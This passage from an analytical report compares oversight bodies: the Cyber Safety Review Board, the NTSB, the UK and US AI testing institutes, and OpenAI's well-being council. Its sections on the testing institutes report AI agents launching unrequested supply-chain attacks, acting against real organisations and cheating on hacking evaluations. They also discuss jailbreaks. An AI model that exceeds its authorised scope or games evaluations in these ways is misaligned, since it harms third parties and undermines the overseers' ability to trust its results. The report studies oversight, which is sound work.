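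The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms with a timetable, and consider delaying new features until security had improved. It wanted all cloud companies to manage their signing keys more carefully, tell victims promptly about attacks, and give customers, at no extra charge, the logs they need to detect an intrusion. The State Department had detected the hackers with the help of logs from a more expensive subscription. The board also asked the government to tighten its security requirements for cloud suppliers.

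Microsoft said it would carry out all of the recommendations. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "Do Security". In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), Jeff Greene, a former official who led the drafting of the board's founding order, presents this as proof that the board could move one of the world's most valuable companies. Greene also advised the chair during the review, so he is hardly neutral, but Nadella's memo did follow the report closely. Microsoft had started a company-wide security programme in November 2023, while the review was under way, so some of the later changes might have happened without the report.

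### The arguments over subpoena power

In 2023 DHS proposed a law to make the board permanent and give it its own budget, full-time staff and a limited power to issue subpoenas. Silvers and Adkins discussed the plan at a security conference that April (Friedman, 2023, *Cyber Safety Review Board leaders discuss progress, next steps*). By the middle of 2024 no member of Congress had introduced the proposal.

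Greene would let the board compel cooperation, under strict controls and perhaps with approval from officials outside it. Microsoft cooperated, but he points out that another company might refuse to supply documents or even meet the board, which could end a review. He expects the board would rarely have to use this power, because companies that knew about it would be less likely to resist. This is plausible, and it fits the NTSB's experience with parties to its investigations.

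Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that it was a mistake to appoint "the competitors of a company that is the subject of a review" to the board, and warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had. Smith had an interest in discrediting a report that criticised his company. But his objection would be more serious if the board could issue subpoenas, since an executive at one cloud company might then vote to demand another's internal documents.

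To limit conflicts of interest, Adkins and two other private-sector board members recused themselves from the Microsoft review, as did three government members, whose agencies sent replacements. This removed the worst conflicts, but the board also lost some of the people who best understood cloud security. Greene proposes temporary voting members to fill such gaps. The NTSB has a better solution, at least for a board with subpoena power. It gets expertise from companies by making them parties to its investigations, but lets only public officials vote.

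Companies might also share less with the government if they thought investigators could use the information later. During the board's last review, of a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks known as Salt Typhoon, Greene found that companies were afraid to tell DHS's cyber agency about attacks because the board was part of it. They were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies. The board had no subpoena power at the time, so withholding that power did not prevent the problem. Greene recommends moving the board out of DHS and waiting until an attack is over before reviewing it, which would address the problem more directly.

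Silvers defended the volunteer model by arguing that a new agency would be expensive, take years to build and draw scarce specialists away from other government work. This is a fair argument against copying the whole NTSB, but a weaker one against a small permanent staff, which DHS itself had requested.

### Why Microsoft answered and Tesla did not

The five carmakers that replied in 2017 are a useful check on the comparison between Tesla and Microsoft. They received the same recommendations as Tesla from the same board, which had the same powers over all six, so subpoena power can't explain why they answered and Tesla didn't.

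Tesla had enough evidence to act. The NTSB knew that Autopilot was on during the crash near Williston and that the driver had relied on it too much. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, about 85% of the total for all carmakers. The NTSB thinks this share is so high partly because Tesla's cars automatically report crashes that other companies never hear about. Tesla disagreed with the NTSB about the remedy. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have made it less useful to customers and harder to present as a step towards a self-driving car.

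Microsoft had other reasons to cooperate. The victims included federal departments that buy its software, and a government that is also a large customer can write stricter security terms into its contracts or buy from other vendors. Congress was also paying attention, and Microsoft could expect to have to explain itself to legislators eventually, although the House hearing came after it had cooperated with the review and so can't have caused that cooperation. This evidence of motive is circumstantial, but it explains the cooperation better than legal authority does, since the board had none over Microsoft.

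Tesla sells mainly to private drivers, many of whom like Autopilot, and a critical letter from the NTSB did not threaten those sales. Tesla changed the software across its fleet when NHTSA, which could order a recall, pressed it to.

The results are also less different than they look. Microsoft accepted the cyber board's recommendations, but the board ceased to exist before it could check whether the company had kept its promise. Tesla made some of the changes the NTSB wanted without accepting any of its recommendations. Neither case counts against the power to compel evidence, which lets investigators contradict a company, or a driver in Katy, on the facts. To get a product changed, they still need a customer, a regulator or a legislature to act on those facts.

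### After the dismissals

In January 2025, immediately after President Trump's inauguration, DHS dismissed every member of the cyber board and of several of its other advisory committees. In a memo, the acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board's Salt Typhoon review was unfinished, and nobody completed it. Trump could not have abolished the NTSB this way, because Congress created it.

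The administration kept the executive order that established the board, so in September 2025 Greene hoped it would appoint new members. Four Democratic senators asked DHS to revive the board, MeriTalk reports. The board still had no members in November 2026. That month Microsoft's Outlook email service failed for nearly a day, and the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency had serious computer failures within days of it. Rosenzweig complained that the public had only the organisations' own explanations and no independent body to check them.

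Break-ins to outside computers by AI systems prompted a proposal in Congress for a stronger board. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). AI companies currently set the terms on which outside evaluators investigate such incidents. The new board could subpoena witnesses when an attack by AI agents affected federal systems or critical infrastructure. It could also examine near misses.

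Markey's design corrects several weaknesses of the cyber board. The president would nominate five members for five-year terms, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to one party. They would have engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists on staff. Like the NTSB, they would investigate without assigning legal fault and leave enforcement to regulators. A company that disliked their recommendations could ignore them, as Tesla did, unless a regulator had the power to act on them.

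## Government AI testing institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often before the developer releases them, whereas the NTSB and the Cyber Safety Review Board started work after a crash or a breach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others allow this testing voluntarily. Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

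### Two institutes without a statute

Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first global summit on AI safety, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out the new remit, which is to study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, but not bias or freedom of speech. The institute works with Ministry of Defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

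The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST formally established it in February 2024, also as an AI Safety Institute (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role largely unchanged. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

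No Act of Parliament gives AISI any power over developers. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises a report in which MPs listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. The American centre also has no statute of its own. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, members of Congress had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing, but none had passed by May 2026. Either government could probably close its institute without new legislation, much as DHS removed the cyber board's members.

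| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, later CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| **Own statute** | None | None |
| **Can demand a model** | No | No |
| **Can delay a release** | No | No |
| **Annual budget** | About $80 million | $10 million |
| **Publishes its test results** | Regularly | Had stopped by August 2026 |

The American centre's budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

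Other parts of the US government can compel developers to act. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to it worldwide. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that the order was issued without a systematic evaluation, after another company found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. Third Way, a think tank, argues for mandatory vetting and so has a reason to present the episode as arbitrary. If its account is right, though, the government stopped the model without relying on its own model testers.

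### How a voluntary test works

Testing begins with an agreement between an institute and a developer. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the American institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes these as a framework for access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson points out, so a company can stop sharing models without penalty. The UK's AI Security Institute makes its own arrangements with developers. Its list of publications includes a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

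The developer then supplies a model, sometimes in a version that the public never gets. American companies give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testers need these versions because they can learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to discuss hacking. With the safeguards reduced, they can measure what a criminal could do with the model after getting past them. Testers also need a version with the safeguards switched on to find out how hard they are to get past. A developer that supplies only one version therefore limits what the institute can learn.

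The version an institute tests may also be unfinished. In November 2025, AISI published results from a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. If a developer keeps training a model or changes its safeguards after handing over a snapshot, the results may not apply to the released model.

The institutes can test a model without its developer's agreement once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of one such model, Kimi K3, and AISI has tested others from China. But an institute that waits for publication loses the chance to influence the release, and a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

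The time available for testing can affect the results. AISI has found that AI agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computing power. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. If a developer offers access shortly before a fixed launch date, the institute may have to either test only a few abilities or test many of them poorly.

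Testers also have to check how a model reached its answer. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, told the Associated Press that examiners who look only at the final result can miss a serious mistake, such as when an agent books the right flight but does something badly wrong while booking it. AISI has released software that helps evaluators follow an agent's actions and check their interpretation against the record. This kind of review takes more time than counting correct answers.

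The institute gives its findings to the developer, which can use them to fix the model. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback for OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements could not require either company to make changes or reply to the feedback.

The two institutes publish their results last, if at all. In late 2024 they published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They have good reason to leave out some details, since a full account of a jailbreak or a cyberattack would help anyone trying to repeat it. Readers cannot check whether the institutes left out a detail to protect the public or to spare the developer embarrassment.

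### GPT-6 Astra

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in September 2026 that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 28 September the institute published an evaluation in which Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations that nobody had asked it to carry out. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or a supplier that the real target relies on. AISI found these unrequested attacks more often in Astra than in earlier OpenAI models.

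A comparison of this kind takes many runs. If a model attacks without permission in 6% of runs, and each run is independent, a tester who does only ten runs has about a 54% chance of never seeing the behaviour.

OpenAI had given a more favourable account. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI based this on its own evaluations.

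Both findings can be true. Astra may stay within its instructions more often across many kinds of task but exceed them more often in a particular hacking simulation. Part of that increase could come from Astra being better at hacking than the earlier model, rather than more likely to disobey. But a company deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised on its network would want to know both results, and OpenAI's summary alone would have made the company too confident.

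It would also have had to wait for AISI's evaluation. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, as AFP reported, 25 days before the institute published. The institutes give developers private feedback, so OpenAI may have known of the finding earlier, but its first customers did not have the published evaluation.

This finding is difficult to connect to any change in Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, on the earlier model, describes a general process in which the company reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. That process concerns users who get around the safeguards, whereas AISI had found a model exceeding its instructions without any such user. The description also doesn't specify which tester reported a problem or what OpenAI changed in response.

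Evidence that the institute improves models in general is a little better, though it comes mostly from interested parties. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their work with the AI Security Institute. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published at the same time, listed strengthening the companies' systems and informing governments as its two purposes. That December, the British government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that safeguards were improving and that the institute was working with companies on them, but that testers could still bypass every system's protections in some way.

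AISI's reports may well have contributed to the improvement, but developers were also searching for weaknesses on their own. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. To tell the institute's influence from the company's own work, an outsider would need a list of findings, the developer's reply to each and the result of a second test. The NTSB publishes much of this for its recommendations.

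### The American agreements of 2026

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where examiners can use secret information about hostile governments' aims.

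Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of safeguards. Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but Meta was not among the five companies.

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This shows that the voluntary system produced a substantial amount of work on a small budget. The figure does not show how many models were examined before release, or how often the centre found a serious problem or a company fixed one. *Trump adm to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (Rozen, Acharya and Shakil) reports that the details of the May agreements soon disappeared from the department's website, which left outsiders with less information.

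The day before the May announcement, reports said that the administration might use an executive order to make pre-release review mandatory, partly because of the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The order that Trump signed on 2 June instead led to a voluntary framework for testing whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finished the framework by its deadline and begun talks on the next steps. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company during a test.

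The framework gives testers a common purpose and companies some idea of what the government wants to examine. It doesn't stop a company from refusing to take part, or from withdrawing when a test threatens its launch. Third Way objects that a developer can withdraw at any time. The White House may have judged that companies would rather take part than risk a mandatory scheme. Executives from four of the companies were due to discuss new safeguards at the White House on the day Stanciuc's report appeared.

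### Who tests first

AISI's access was unreliable even before the American government became involved. At the 2023 summit, developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was concerned in 2024 by Politico's reports that the institute had been unable to get some of these models. Other companies cooperated. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

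In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. De Zoete acknowledged this in his letter to MPs but stressed that AISI had tested Astra. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, although other reports name only Mythos 5.1.

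Later that month, Politico reported a possible explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government responded that AISI continued to work closely with American officials and both companies.

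A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That could be true, since American testers may have had Astra before the British did. But Mint described the request as a change for AISI, which had routinely tested models before release.

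The security argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous if attackers get it, especially with its safeguards reduced, and a government might reasonably want to repair its own systems before more people have access. AISI had also had an accident during a routine test, in which AI agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident, changed its security arrangements and in October published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

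However, better containment, rather than testing a model in America first, would make a British laboratory safer. The developers needed better containment too, since their own tests had led to break-ins. Also, if the developer doesn't move its launch date, every week that American testers spend on a model leaves the British a week less to test it.

The White House had only made a request, which a company could in principle have refused. But Bloomberg noted that the government had earlier stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, apparently a reference to the June directive. A developer that had just seen a model suspended would have had good reason to treat the request almost as an order.

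The administration soon changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Narayan confirmed the next day that testing had resumed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the models included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes the resumption to work with developers and the US government.

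The interruption was public for less than three weeks, so it may have done little direct harm. But it showed that AISI needs consent from the US government as well as the developer, and that a British minister could recover access only by persuasion.

### American testers and the White House

The office that asked companies to withhold models from Britain also has a role in running the American centre. In spring 2026, Lutnick invited the office's head, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

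On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which PBS News also carries as *AP sources* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CNA's report relied on an unnamed White House official, so the two accounts support each other, though neither has a named source.

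Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. The centre was never as independent as the NTSB, because it belongs to a department whose head serves the president. But moving its staff closer to the officials who make AI policy would give those officials more chances to see inconvenient results before anyone else. Others thought the centre might gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because a president is more likely to act on a warning from his own advisers, but the public is less likely to hear about it.

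The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre or say who would control its findings. In a statement, it said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science and technology council for a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

The centre was already in a weak position to resist pressure. In April 2026 the government had pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Concern about a tester's ties to a company he would test is reasonable, although Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months,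 and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

The loss of published reports is more serious. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so companies wanting a weaker tester can't fully explain the halt. Outsiders could compare AISI's evaluation of Astra with the developer's claims, but they cannot do the same with the centre's results. FACA's open-records rules don't help, because they exclude groups made up wholly of federal employees.

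AISI publishes much more, but it has also had accountability problems. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting, and had then received a date when its members were unavailable.

### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary testing can start quickly. By February 2024, three months after the summit, AISI had begun testing models before release. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. More than a year later, Britain still had no such law, and AISI would have missed several generations of models if it had waited for one.

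Cooperation can also give testers access that would be hard to specify in a statute. AISI has examined the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems, which it could not have done with only a copy of a model. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's access. According to IT Pro's *Reports*, Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that early access was "really, really unique" to Britain and the United States, and that he cared more about safety than about the mechanism. He was willing to consider compulsory testing if necessary.

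Government testers also bring expertise that the nonprofit evaluators who work with AI companies usually lack. They can consult intelligence agencies about real attacks and examine weapons risks without putting dangerous information in private hands. These are good reasons to have a government institute, but they don't show that its access to models should be voluntary, since an official with a security clearance could test a model just as well if a law required the developer to supply it.

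The argument about trust is stronger, because developers may share less with a body that can punish them. But companies give the NTSB technical help knowing that it can subpoena them, so legal power and cooperation are compatible. Trust is also least useful in the cases that matter most, because a developer that expects a damaging result just before an expensive launch has a much stronger reason to delay or narrow a test than one with a safe model.

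### The case for statutory power

The MPs who listed the ten weaknesses want to keep AISI as a technical adviser and create a separate regulator. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or ban deployment, and suspend a service. Developers of the riskiest systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access and undergo another assessment after a material change. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and AISI would supply evidence.

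This division resembles the one between the NTSB and the road-safety regulator, and it answers much of the objection about trust, since AISI itself would not penalise anyone. At present, AISI can respond to a bad result by warning the developer and the government, and then publishing. Under the MPs' plan, it could refer the matter to a body able to stop the release, although, as the NTSB found with Tesla, referral helps only if the regulator is willing to act.

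Statutory power has drawbacks. Mandatory tests could delay useful models, and a regulator might keep requiring the tests in its rules after they became outdated. A power to prohibit deployment also invites political interference. Third Way responds to this last objection by arguing that ad hoc decisions based on relationships already look political, and that a fixed procedure would make them look less political. The directive on Fable 5 supports that argument, provided the procedure requires officials to publish their reasons.

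The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes an earlier British government plan, known from press reports, for a bill to make the companies' commitments legally binding and move AISI to arm's length from ministers, but the bill never appeared. By the autumn of 2026, Britain still had no comprehensive AI law. The government did not support a backbench MP's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of passing.

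The more realistic route is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government planned its own changes to the bill, which Narayan said on 12 October would help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

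Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement gave regulators no extra powers, set no deadlines and required nothing of AI developers. She pointed out that even incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply to the operators of essential services that AI systems attack, not to the companies that make the systems. As Narayan described them, the plans would do more to help Britain respond to an incident than to give AISI access to a model before release.

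A British statute would also have limits that an American one would not, because most of the leading developers are American. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the European Union has attached legal duties to its own market. A company might then comply, delay its British launch or withdraw the product. But if the US government forbade the company to share the model, British law could only keep the product off the British market, and AISI still could not test it.

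## Expert panels appointed by technology companies

Some technology companies appoint panels of outside experts. The company picks the members, decides which plans to show them, and can usually end the arrangement when it likes. The British and American testing institutes also depend on developers for access, but the developers don't choose the testers. OpenAI, the police-equipment maker Axon and Meta have each set up an expert panel and had a serious dispute with it.

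### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, when families were already suing it over harm they said ChatGPT had done to their children. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the eight original members. Seven were researchers or clinicians: David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, Mathilde Cerioli of the non-profit everyone.AI, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College, Sara Johansen of Stanford, David Mohr of Northwestern and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. The eighth, Robert Ross, began as a paediatrician and later ran a large health foundation. By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed six people, without Johansen and Przybylski, and gave no reason for the change.

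OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council members' role as "to advise us, pose questions and help define" healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI planned regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. A separate group from OpenAI's Global Physician Network would test ChatGPT's responses to users, so the council would depend largely on what OpenAI's staff told it.

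When OpenAI announced its expert panel, it said, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." It did not say how long members would serve, whether they could publish their advice, or whether the company had to respond to it. Federal officials also have the final say on their advisory committees' recommendations, but those committees must meet in public.

OpenAI did give one example of advice it had used. Before the council formally existed, the company consulted some of its members about parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of those messages. This is OpenAI's own account, but it is specific and plausible.

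### The plan for sexual conversations

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI had not mentioned erotica when it introduced the council, which had first met the week before.

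Altman said that OpenAI had been strict because it worried about unhealthy attachments to AI, and that it could now relax most of the restrictions. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults". He told critics of the plan that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company aimed to launch the feature in December 2025 but missed that date.

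In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on its progress, and the members reportedly objected unanimously. They warned that users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead despite the council's concerns.

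Everything known about that meeting comes from the Journal's reporting, and the accounts of it do not name the member who made the remark. The Decoder describes a unanimous vote, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* mentions only a unanimous warning. A vote would suggest that the council had a procedure for reaching a formal position, and OpenAI has described no such procedure.

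Some of OpenAI's employees shared the council's concerns. NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases* reports that internal documents seen by the Journal listed compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships among the risks. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, had told colleagues she opposed the feature. OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence in early January, alleging that she had discriminated against a male employee, according to Futurism. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Her case is weak evidence that OpenAI punished dissent, since the two sides dispute the facts, but other employees may have concluded that it did.

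OpenAI responded publicly to the council's warning by describing a limited product. A spokesperson told the Journal that the feature would produce text closer to "smut" than to pornography, with no erotic images, voice or video. The company was also training its models to discourage users from forming an exclusive bond with the chatbot, and had set up a team to study the well-being of young users. These measures address some of the council's fears, though nobody has shown that OpenAI took them because of the council.

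### One minor in eight

OpenAI planned to keep minors out of erotic conversations with software that estimates a user's age from signals such as conversation topics and how the person uses the account. At one stage of testing, the software reportedly classed about 12% of minors as adults. The Journal also cited an internal estimate that 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the same error rate applied to all of them, 12 million minors would have had access.

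The true number could be lower. Some young users give their real age when they register, so OpenAI doesn't need to guess it, and others would never ask for erotica. But the minors who want it have the most reason to lie about their age, and for them the software would be the main barrier.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the error rate as about 10% and interprets this as the system potentially misclassifying one user in ten. That differs from the share of minors the software classifies as adults, which can be high even if the software makes few mistakes overall, because most users may be adults. OpenAI can reduce that share by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as an adult, but the software will then wrongly restrict more adults, who will have to prove their age or go without the restricted features.

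OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both claims may be true, but they don't address the council's objection. An error rate that other companies accept for advertising or violent films might still be too high for a product that can form a sexual relationship with a 14-year-old.

The software still had serious weaknesses that autumn. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested ChatGPT on accounts registered to adults, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. Over a week, its testers sent 982 prompts about middle school, puberty, homework and similar topics, and in some they said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but never moved the accounts to the version for teenagers. OpenAI's software also considers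 how old an account is and how its owner normally behaves, so a week of test prompts may have given it less evidence than a real teenager's use would. Even so, a system that doesn't react when users say they are 13 is not ready to keep minors from accessing erotica.

### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI missed its December launch date for ChatGPT's adult mode, then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that internal caution and unsolved technical problems were also reasons.

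On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature, and the next day the company said the feature was on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). OpenAI said that it did not yet have enough "empirical evidence" on erotic chats and emotional attachment, and that it wanted to research them over the long term and concentrate on its main products. It closed its video generator, Sora, the same week.

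The Financial Times' unnamed sources described two further problems. OpenAI had trained its models for years to avoid sexual content and found this hard to reverse safely. When engineers trained them on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Some investors also asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* adds that investors had just seen a scandal over Grok, a rival chatbot that had made fake nude images of real people, and that one senior OpenAI employee had resigned over the plan.

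The order of events rules out some explanations:

| Possible cause | Missed December launch | Delay in early March | Indefinite hold in late March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Council's January warning** | No, it came later | Possible | Possible |
| **Technical problems** | Possible | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Yes, according to unnamed sources |
| **Press reports of the warning** | No | No, they came later | Possible |
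| **Investors' doubts** | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, according to unnamed sources |
| **Other priorities** | No evidence | Yes, according to OpenAI | Yes, according to OpenAI |

The strongest evidence against the council's influence is that OpenAI reportedly told it the plan would go ahead regardless. If the age software had worked well and the models had been easy to control, the company would probably have launched the feature over its advisers' unanimous objection. After the Journal published their warning, OpenAI still said the feature was coming.

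There is also some evidence that the council had influence. When OpenAI shelved the feature, one reason it gave was the lack of research on emotional attachment, the council's main concern. But a company that drops a feature for commercial reasons may prefer to present the decision as prudent, and staff had raised the same concern internally.

The Next Web's own judgment, which fits the timing, is that the investors may have been decisive. Publicity probably mattered mostly through its effect on them, because they worried about OpenAI's reputation and had just learned from newspapers that its own experts expected the product to harm people. If so, the council's advice had more effect after someone leaked it than in the meeting. Someone who counted only outcomes would record that OpenAI had followed its advisers. Similarly, the FDA can appear to follow a committee when it had other reasons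 for its decision.

OpenAI has postponed ChatGPT's adult content option but hasn't abandoned it. As of 6 September 2026, the company had still set no date for the release and ChatGPT restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Axon's armed drones

Axon makes the Taser, an electric stun weapon, and most of the body cameras that American police wear. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board whose members included academics, civil-liberties lawyers and people from policing. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, because the technology was unreliable and made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

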